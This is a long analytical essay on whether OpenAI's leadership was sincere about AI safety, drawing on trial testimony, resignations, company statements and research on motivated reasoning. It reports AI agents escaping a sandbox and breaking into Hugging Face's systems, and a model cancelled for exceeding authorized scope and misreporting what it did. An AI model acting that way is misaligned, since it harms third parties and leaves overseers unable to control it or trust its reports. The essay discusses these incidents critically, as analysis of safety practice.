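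Sutskever clearly meant what he said. He told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had little obvious reason to hurt OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it, which had grown since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees, although he now runs a rival AI company.

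It is less clear how much Sutskever knew firsthand. In the deposition he said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had checked the memo's claims with the people involved, he repeatedly said he hadn't. For example, he had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him.

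The most serious allegation for safety involves the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever headed one section of the memo by accusing Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of that board. At trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If that happened, it comes close to the worst version of the charge, in which a leader invents a reason to skip a safety check.

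But Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about it. By October 2025 he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, adding that his knowledge was secondhand. No new facts had changed his view, but he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge "for matters like this".

He did have firsthand knowledge of one episode. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have been lying, or he may have hated disappointing people and agreed with whoever was in the room.

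The directors' accounts support Sutskever on the general pattern. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, quoted former board members as describing a history of "withholding information" and "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company". Toner testified by video that the firing had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern relating to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley, in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". *The Atlantic*, in a passage included in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, reported that the board had already found Altman less than forthcoming about several issues, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. The magazine spoke to more than 90 current and former employees.

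A judgment carries more weight when several people reach it, though less than it seems to if they were sharing evidence. The directors had asked Sutskever for his screenshots, and he had got most of them from Murati. The breach that *The Atlantic* describes is more useful as evidence because the board had learned of it before Sutskever made his case.

Altman rejects all of this. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm that investigated after his return found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in firing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's account of *The New Yorker*'s findings, so outsiders can't check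 how the lawyers assessed the charge that he had lied.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever also called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He described a call that weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and let Anthropic's leaders take over, which Toner seemed to support most. The merger discussion came after the firing, and directors who had lost trust in Altman and feared for the mission might well have looked for help from a company they considered more careful, so the call doesn't necessarily show that some of them simply preferred a rival.

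Even if Altman did mislead his colleagues, he may not have been lying about safety. He could have told two executives what each wanted to hear and still sincerely believed that OpenAI should build AGI first. He also wasn't the only one making decisions. Murati supplied most of the evidence against him, but according to Kahn's sources, she was also among the executives involved in refusing Superalignment's requests for chips. It's hard to reconcile both facts with an account that blames one dishonest chief executive.

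### The promise of nonprofit control

In April 2025, twelve former employees made a different complaint. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business, and they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. In the brief, they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that more than 30 people signed an open letter called "Not For Private Gain" less than two weeks later. Nine of them had worked at OpenAI, and five of those had also joined the brief: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

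The signatories wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed, asking them to halt the restructuring and make sure that the nonprofit kept control. They argued that the plan would violate a duty to the public, who are the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and strip the two attorneys general of their power to protect the public. They pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had themselves stressed in 2023 that these safeguards would keep the company focused on its long-term mission.

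OpenAI answered that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. It said that Anthropic had a similar structure and that "some of these former employees now work" there. The letter's organizers replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

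OpenAI completed a restructuring that October, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes as keeping the nonprofit in control. So OpenAI did not formally break the promise in the way the signatories feared. But formal control matters only if the board uses it, and McCauley testified that she had growing doubts about that well before the restructuring. The brief is good evidence that staff heard the promise and relied on it when they joined, but it can't show whether the executives who made it were insincere, because executives who believed in nonprofit control would have recruited people in the same way.

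At the trial, Altman argued that circumstances had changed OpenAI's plan. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he called the charge of stealing a charity difficult to "wrap my head around" and said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. He had told Musk much the same by text in October 2022, before Musk sued, so he is unlikely to have invented the explanation for the trial. He also said OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity". In January 2026, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. But the charity's size mostly addresses concerns about money, and the former employees were worried about who would control AGI.

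A better case for bad faith comes from Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before becoming chief executive of Anthropic. He kept more than 200 pages of notes, which *The New Yorker* obtained. According to Tech Brew's summary of them, his top safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment was to protect the pledge in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

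If Amodei's notes are right, OpenAI kept advertising a promise after giving Microsoft the power to block it. Somebody agreed to that term, so it's hard to explain this as forgetfulness or a gradual change of heart. The negotiators may have thought the clause would never apply, and accepted the veto to secure an investment they considered essential. That would be easier to forgive if they had told the public. Amodei went on to found OpenAI's main competitor and wrote privately that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", so he was hardly neutral. The contract would be better evidence than his notes, since it would show what Microsoft could veto and who signed.

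### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit put some of these people under oath and many of their private messages into the public record, but it did not decide whether anyone had lied. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given OpenAI $38 million. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and wanted the for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

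OpenAI won, but the case didn't settle whether its leaders had knowingly gone back on their word. The trial was also a poor test of the safety arguments. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, and remarked on the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, came closest to the subject. She testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her time there. She left when OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, because she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. On cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily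 needed to achieve the mission".

In Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, she did not accuse anyone of lying. Her account fits a company whose beliefs changed as it grew at least as well as it fits one that never meant what it said. According to the report, she also heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, which it had already done in May of that year. The mistake, whether hers or the reporter's, shows how easily a later account can confuse the order of events, which often distinguishes a lie from a change of mind.

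The most revealing document was Brockman's private journal. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, emailed him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On November 6, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." The judge cited the email and that last passage in January 2026 when she refused to throw out Musk's fraud claim.

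This is about as close as anyone gets to the father's text message. Brockman knew what he wanted, knew what Musk wanted to hear, and saw that saying it would be dishonest. Musk's lawyers treated the journal as an admission. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that they show the opposite. By its account, Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms. They thought it would be deceptive to agree and then create a for-profit without him, so they never agreed, and they had told Musk and his staff what they preferred.

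OpenAI has the better argument about that passage, because Brockman wrote that he couldn't say something because it would be a lie, and at that point he was refusing to lie. Another line is harder to explain. Brockman imagined a nasty fight over turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and wrote of Musk that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The word "correctly" is damaging because Brockman was accepting that Musk's story would be true if they went ahead. In 2019, after Musk had left, OpenAI did create a for-profit arm, though under the nonprofit's control.

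In the papers, the reasons for wanting a for-profit range from noble to greedy. OpenAI's leaders thought they would eventually need $10 billion, which donors were unlikely to provide. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* also quotes an unsigned note from August 2017, apparently by Brockman, that includes the question "What will take me to $1B?" Both motives could be real, and OpenAI's need for funding would have made a desire for personal wealth much easier to accept.

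The same papers reflect almost as badly on Musk. According to notes OpenAI published of a September 2017 call, he wanted to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company that was still "essentially philanthropic", and said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He may have believed the story, but he had the change in mind first. He later claimed that the others had deceived him.

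This evidence concerns what OpenAI's founders told Musk, a donor, about its legal form. It doesn't show that they disbelieved their warnings about AI. Brockman's journal can only show what he was thinking, and whether the founders deceived Musk also depends on what Musk heard. PC Gamer's writer, who thinks Musk has a point, found an exchange from that December in which the founders raised the b-corp with him, though much less forcefully than Brockman had in private. They were apparently less than frank with Musk, but they didn't hide the idea from him.

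## The view that both sides were sincere and disagreed about strategy

Jan Leike described a disagreement when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, though he had better grounds than most for saying that the company had deceived him. People familiar with his team said it got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his thread on X, where he wrote that he had differed with the leadership over the company's "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point".

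People who fear the same danger often disagree about what to do. This view attributes most of what happened at OpenAI to such disagreement, and it does not require that anyone lied or deceived themselves.

### What Leike wanted and what Altman and Brockman replied

Leike thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reprints passages in which he listed security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment among the neglected problems. He called them "quite hard to get right" and worried that the company wasn't on course to solve them. He also wrote that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind".

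He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to act with a seriousness that matched their work, and told them he was counting on them to change the culture. He evidently still thought the company was worth saving. His appeal is better evidence of his view of the staff than of his view of Altman.

Altman and Brockman answered Leike the next day in a joint statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints in full. They thanked him and said that they had called for international governance of AGI before it was popular, and that their teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", they wrote, and they thought "empirical understanding" could help show the way. They argued that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a very tight feedback loop because nobody can imagine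 every future scenario. They didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releasing more capable systems, and said it was fine if that delayed launches.

Neowin found the statement long-winded and a bit vague, which is fair. Altman and Brockman never mentioned computing power, even though Leike had publicly complained about it the day before. But the two sides really did disagree, despite the polite tone.

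Suppose a company has 100 chips for safety. Someone with Leike's priorities would use a large share of them to work out how to control AI smarter than people before anyone builds it. Someone with Altman and Brockman's priorities would rather test the strongest existing model and fix what breaks, expecting much of the earlier work to be wasted because guesses about future systems tend to be wrong. Both could be equally frightened of a catastrophe. The better choice depends largely on how closely the next system will resemble the last one. Studying today's models is good preparation if dangerous AI arrives gradually, but researchers need to work out how to control it in advance if it arrives suddenly or behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

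### The case for iterative deployment

In *Our principles* (2026), Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know how the release would affect society. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in steps, which he describes as "one of the most important things we've figured out".

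The argument starts from how badly developers predict what will happen when they release their models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, for example, Brockman said that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022 and saw few signs that anyone would want it. He expected GPT-4 to be the model that changed things, and thought of ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the infrastructure working first. Demand then broke every system the company had. Developers who couldn't tell whether the public would like ChatGPT probably couldn't have listed the ways the public would misuse it either.

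Defenders of gradual release argue that it is better to discover surprises while models are too weak for the surprises to do much harm. Gradual release is also meant to give society time to adapt. A company that holds back everything for five years doesn't necessarily spare the world any danger, because it may just release five years of change all at once.

The hardest part of the case to answer is that safety research needs capable models. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) describes deep learning as largely an experimental science in which advances in alignment have generally come mixed up with advances in capability. His best example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad intent. Nobody could have developed it before models reasoned in words, so a lab that had stopped building more capable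 models in 2022 to think about safety would have lacked one of the field's most useful tools.

Altman adds that OpenAI doesn't rely on iterative deployment alone and still has to make the systems themselves safe. Gradual release can only work if failures show up quickly and do damage that people can repair, and if the fix for one model helps with the next.

Evidence against the policy would therefore include a failure happening again after the company says it has fixed it, and serious failures during development, before anyone could have learned from a release. Releases that come too close together would also undermine the policy, because society needs time to adjust to each one and few institutions can adapt to anything in a month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September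 2026, followed it with two more models within weeks and was planning another for October.

The worst evidence would be that failures are becoming more harmful faster than the company is learning to prevent them, because it could then improve constantly and still be heading for disaster. Suppose each new generation of models fails half as often as the one before, but each failure does three times as much damage. Total harm rises by half with each generation, and after four generations it is about five times what it was.

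### Robinson's objection

David Robinson thinks this is roughly what is happening. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for deciding which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they need), so he knew iterative deployment first-hand. In his October 2026 essay explaining his resignation, he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes both passages.

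His main example is the Hugging Face incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't released those agents to anyone. Gradual release gives the public time to adapt, but it doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while it is still being tested.

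OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. According to Robinson's essay, as described in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a monitor raised the alarm during a training run, but it took two and a half hours for a person to shut the run down. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

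Ignorance doesn't fully explain the first failure, either. In February, OpenAI had discussed the coming wave of models that could hack, and Brockman told Stratechery that some of the company's best engineers began building a much more secure sandbox early in the year. When the interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't used its models to test its own defences sooner, Brockman said that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time, but that weaker models would have found much less. That's a reasonable point about the models, but it is less reassuring about a strategy that is supposed to make people act on what they learn.

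Robinson wants nuclear-style safeguards, including layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". He said he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He also wants researchers to develop ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before anyone builds much stronger ones.

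A defender of iterative deployment could reply that aviation is a strange example for critics of trial and error to cite. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators spent decades studying crashes, and nobody yet knows what hidden flaw in AI will prove comparable to metal fatigue in aircraft. But a crash destroys only one aircraft, and the investigators don't work for the airline. Robinson's objection is strongest where a single failure could do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

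Robinson doesn't accuse the people he disagrees with of dishonesty. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote. He blames a Silicon Valley confidence that people can always solve problems once they appear. That confidence has served software companies well because they can usually fix a bad update by the next morning, and an engineer could bring it to AI without thinking about money. But Robinson also says that staff were too busy sprinting to think much about big changes, and a company that profits from that pace has little reason to give them the time.

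According to Constantin, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These repairs are sensible, but fixing things after a failure is still trial and error, so they don't address Robinson's complaint that the failures are getting bigger.

In September, OpenAI's foundation had added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee with the final say on safety decisions. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and is at least as worried as Robinson. 华尔街见闻 reports that he wrote of a real risk that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and that Robinson quoted him. Leaders who wanted only people who agreed with them would have picked someone else, so his appointment is some evidence that they were sincere, though how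 he votes will be better evidence.

### Leavers without a grievance and staff who stayed

Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024, after six years there, fits the sincere reading best. He said that no frontier company was ready, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question. If he was right about the leaders, they agreed that no company was ready yet and may have disagreed with him only about whether OpenAI would be ready in time.

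Brundage left largely because he wanted more independence. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. Kokotajlo thought such restrictions had a chilling effect, but Brundage, who worked under them for years, didn't allege a bad motive.

But he didn't think good intentions were enough. He warned that private and public interests can diverge, and he wanted regulation to narrow the gap. He told colleagues they had an obligation to speak up because OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. He also said the company needed employees who cared deeply about its mission, which suggests he didn't consider it a fraud.

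Caitlin Kalinowski was just as careful when she resigned over the Pentagon contract, writing that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team", Gizmodo reported. Courtesy like this is weak evidence on its own. People who leave may want their old employer to keep listening to them, and accusing someone of lying is legally risky even when the accusation is true.

Some of the people who stayed at OpenAI also saw the danger. Pachocki describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. They remained at the office, wondering how to alert people. He says OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had first planned because its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI affects the world.

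He also published unwelcome news about his own company's work, writing that OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, which it has mainly counted on to check whether its alignment methods work. He did this days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a bad time for the company's marketing.

Pachocki anticipates the charge of rationalization. He thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world needs them to defend against other AI, then warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". In a footnote about o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, he says the company hid the model's written reasoning from users mainly to keep it useful for monitoring, but also to stop rivals from copying the model. That may be true, and he deserves some credit for mentioning the second reason. But both reasons supported the same design,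 so even the people who chose it may struggle to say how much each one counted.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

Restraint that goes against a company's interests is better evidence of sincerity than anything its staff write. OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

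OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned such run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. A significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new security standards. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitors used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity they watched. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

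Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman presented the pause as a promise kept, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. The usual argument for racing is that a careful company shouldn't stop while a rival continues, but OpenAI did stop for at least two weeks.

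OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations less than three weeks after announcing the pause, according to The Next Web (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that Altman said the company had taken extra time to meet the safety and alignment standards the model required. The released version refused some advanced hacking tasks. A short delay may be right if the safeguards were ready, but a company gives up much less in a short delay than in a long one.

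In late September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to handle more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorized, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI also paused training in early October, when Robinson's essay appeared, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

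The August pause is better evidence than the cancellation, though less dramatic. An assistant that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company that cared only about sales might well have cancelled it. Holding back the largest training run has no such obvious commercial benefit. Even so, OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and carrying on as if nothing had happened would have looked terrible.

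All this makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's leaders are insincere about safety. It's much more likely that they mean what they say and still underestimate risks until the evidence becomes impossible to ignore. But the company's restraint in 2026 can't settle what they believed in 2024, when Leike asked for chips and didn't get them.

### Why honest judgments so often suited the company

OpenAI's leaders kept reaching conclusions that helped the company grow. If they had been weighing the evidence fairly, they would probably have concluded more often that they should do less.

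Defenders of the sincere reading first argue that the people who joined were those who already believed in the strategy. Brockman told Stratechery that he ran a weekly reading group about AI safety while he was at Stripe, a payments company, and decided that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so he had no shares in it to protect. Even if he wrote the unsigned 2017 note about reaching $1 billion, he held this belief before then.

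The same sorting happens between organizations. If ten groups of honest, worried researchers had considered AGI in 2015, five might have concluded that they must build it to make it safe, and five that they should only study it and warn people. A decade later, some of the builders would have raised billions, while the other groups would still be small. Anyone who then asked why the heads of frontier companies all hold such a profitable belief would be overlooking the researchers whose opposite conclusion kept them from starting such companies.

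A lab pursuing safety would also need many of the same resources as one pursuing profit. If Pachocki is right that only labs at the frontier can influence AGI, both would want the best researchers and as many chips as they could get. And people with no stake in the companies sometimes agree with them, as some outside opponents of SB 1047 did.

These are good answers, but they explain who holds a belief better than why the same person's beliefs change. Brundage was worried when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, because the nonprofit was part of what had attracted him. He came around after looking into the details, and found it reassuring that so many colleagues had raised the same concern. Altman came to see the fear about GPT-2 as misplaced. Both may simply have learned something, but the harmlessness of a weak model is little evidence that a strong one is safe, and colleagues who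 share a worry can talk each other out of it as easily as act on it.

OpenAI became more cautious in August 2026, when it announced that it was strengthening its security, monitoring and alignment work, three of the things on Leike's list from May 2024. Believers in trial and error can say that this is how the strategy is supposed to work, since people who learn from evidence should sometimes become more cautious. But Leike had asked for these changes more than two years before the break-in.

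## How motivated reasoning can be told from sincere disagreement

An executive who honestly concluded that his company should race to build AGI will give much the same speech as one who talked himself into it. Both believe what they are saying, so asking them won't help tell them apart. Psychologists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with students, auditors and bankers. They have learned a lot about how people come to believe what suits them, but it is still very hard to show that a particular person has done so.

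### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. A doctor reading a stranger's scan mostly wants to be accurate, but if the scan is her son's, she also badly wants it to show nothing wrong.

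According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their search for evidence is biased. A student who hopes to do well at university remembers her good marks more easily than her bad ones, and doesn't notice that she would have remembered different marks if she had hoped for something else. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

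Clever people may be freer to believe what suits them, because they are better at arguing for it. This is somewhat worrying for companies that hire exceptionally clever people.

Careful attention to evidence doesn't do much to prevent motivated reasoning. In an experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, people read a study linking caffeine to a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers rated the study's methods as less sound than light consumers did, but they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones. So an executive who concedes his critics' best points may still be giving all of their points too little weight.

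Wanting to be accurate does help. People who expect to justify their judgments to others think harder and make fewer of several common errors. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this expectation helped only if people were told before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards had no effect, even though they had not yet made up their minds. A safety team that learns at the last minute that a regulator will question its conclusions may therefore benefit little, because it has already done most of its reading.

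### Giving people a side at random

Experiments that assign people a side at random give the best evidence that wanting something can cause people to believe it. If a coin toss decides which side someone argues, their earlier opinions can't explain why they end up agreeing with that side.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments they had run with colleagues. Participants played the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit, read the case materials and negotiated a settlement. In a 1995 version with 94 participants, some learned their side before reading the materials and others only afterwards. All of them wanted to win by the time they bargained, but pairs who had known their sides while reading disagreed much more about what would be fair and what a judge would award, even though they could earn money for accuracy.

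Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, put these effects at about one standard deviation, which is large, and report that a later replication found effects about half that size. The result suggests that much of the bias arises while people are taking in the evidence. The views people at AI companies held before they had anything to gain, such as Brockman's when he ran his reading group at Stripe, therefore deserve extra weight.

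Self-serving judgments can be expensive for the people who make them. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), people bargained in a game where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer their strikes lasted.

To test whether experienced professionals are less prone to motivated reasoning, Schwardmann and his co-authors studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant factual claims were to be true, and how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, one claim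 was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area brought the UK more disadvantages than advantages.

Debaters leaned towards the answers that helped their side. The gap between the two sides was 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the chances of winning. So fifteen minutes of preparing a case had changed what debaters thought an opinion poll had found. Offering €50 for accuracy instead of €5 made no clear difference, and neither did an hour of listening to the other side, even though the debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments afterwards. More experienced debaters were about half as biased on the facts, but just as biased about which side would win.

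These gaps are modest. A 7-point gap could mean one side saying 53% and the other 46%, which would rarely change a decision. The effects were also only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. But the participants had spent 15 minutes on a topic they hadn't chosen, while someone at an AI company may spend five years arguing for its strategy. A weekend tournament can't show whether the bias would grow a great deal over that time or soon level off.

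Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side scored higher. A company that promotes its most persuasive advocates could therefore fill its senior ranks with true believers without anyone intending to.

Many people at AI companies have a duty to judge their employer's products impartially, and auditors are in a similar position. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five deliberately ambiguous sets of accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. This difference appeared even though the client was fictional and no money was at stake. The auditors also had good reason to guard against bias, since they had just come from Arthur Andersen, which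 had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, members of the public played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, negotiating the sale of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent also gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the professors' figure. The sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents apparently believed the case they had argued. They knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

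Some agents earned more when their client got a better price, while others got a flat $9. The difference in pay had no significant effect on their private valuations. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money, but the agents on flat pay were biased too. That fits Kokotajlo's point that the people around an employee, and not just her pay, influence what she believes.

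In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals "moral seduction", because the professionals often don't realize how compromised they are.

### How denial spreads through a group

These experiments all study individuals or pairs. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model to explain how a whole organization can ignore a warning that everyone in it has seen. Everyone in the model gets the same news, which leaves out the usual explanation that people copy colleagues who might know something they don't.

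Each person either carries on with a joint project or stops. What she eventually gets from it, leaving aside the cost of her own effort, is

U = θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E]

Here θ is how good the project really is, and it can be negative. Her own choice is e, which is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she stops. E is the share of her colleagues who carry on. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much her payoff depends on her own choice rather than on theirs.

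Suppose α is 0.2 and bad news arrives that means θ is −10 (both numbers are invented). An engineer who accepts the news stops, so her e is 0 and her expected payoff depends only on her colleagues. That payoff is 0 if they all accept the news and stop too, 0.8 × 0.5 × −10 = −4 if half of them ignore it and carry on, and −8 if all of them carry on.

People in the model also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. Accepting the news is painless for an employee when all her colleagues accept it, but if they are all in denial, she has to live with knowing that they are steering her towards an outcome of −8. So the more her colleagues deny the problem, the more tempted she is to deny it as well. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

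The effect reverses if the project is still worth something after the bad news. If θ is 3 instead of −10, her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm earns her up to 2.4, which makes the truth easier to face, so their denial makes hers less likely. Denial spreads only when people are harmed by their colleagues' mistakes.

Bénabou also worked out when a group can get stuck in either state. Let q be the chance that the news would be good, and write θH and θL for the project's value after good and bad news. Realism and denial can each sustain themselves if

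(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

and if people care about their hopes enough but not too much. With q at 0.8, θH at 10 and θL at −10, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so the condition holds. The same people, with the same pay and the same information, could all face the facts or all ignore them. If α were 0.7, the right side would fall to 3 and the group could no longer settle into either state. So knowing a company's incentives isn't enough to tell anyone which kind of company it is.

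Workers tend to end up as realistic or as deluded as their leaders, because workers can lose their jobs over a manager's delusion, while their own delusions usually do the manager much less harm.

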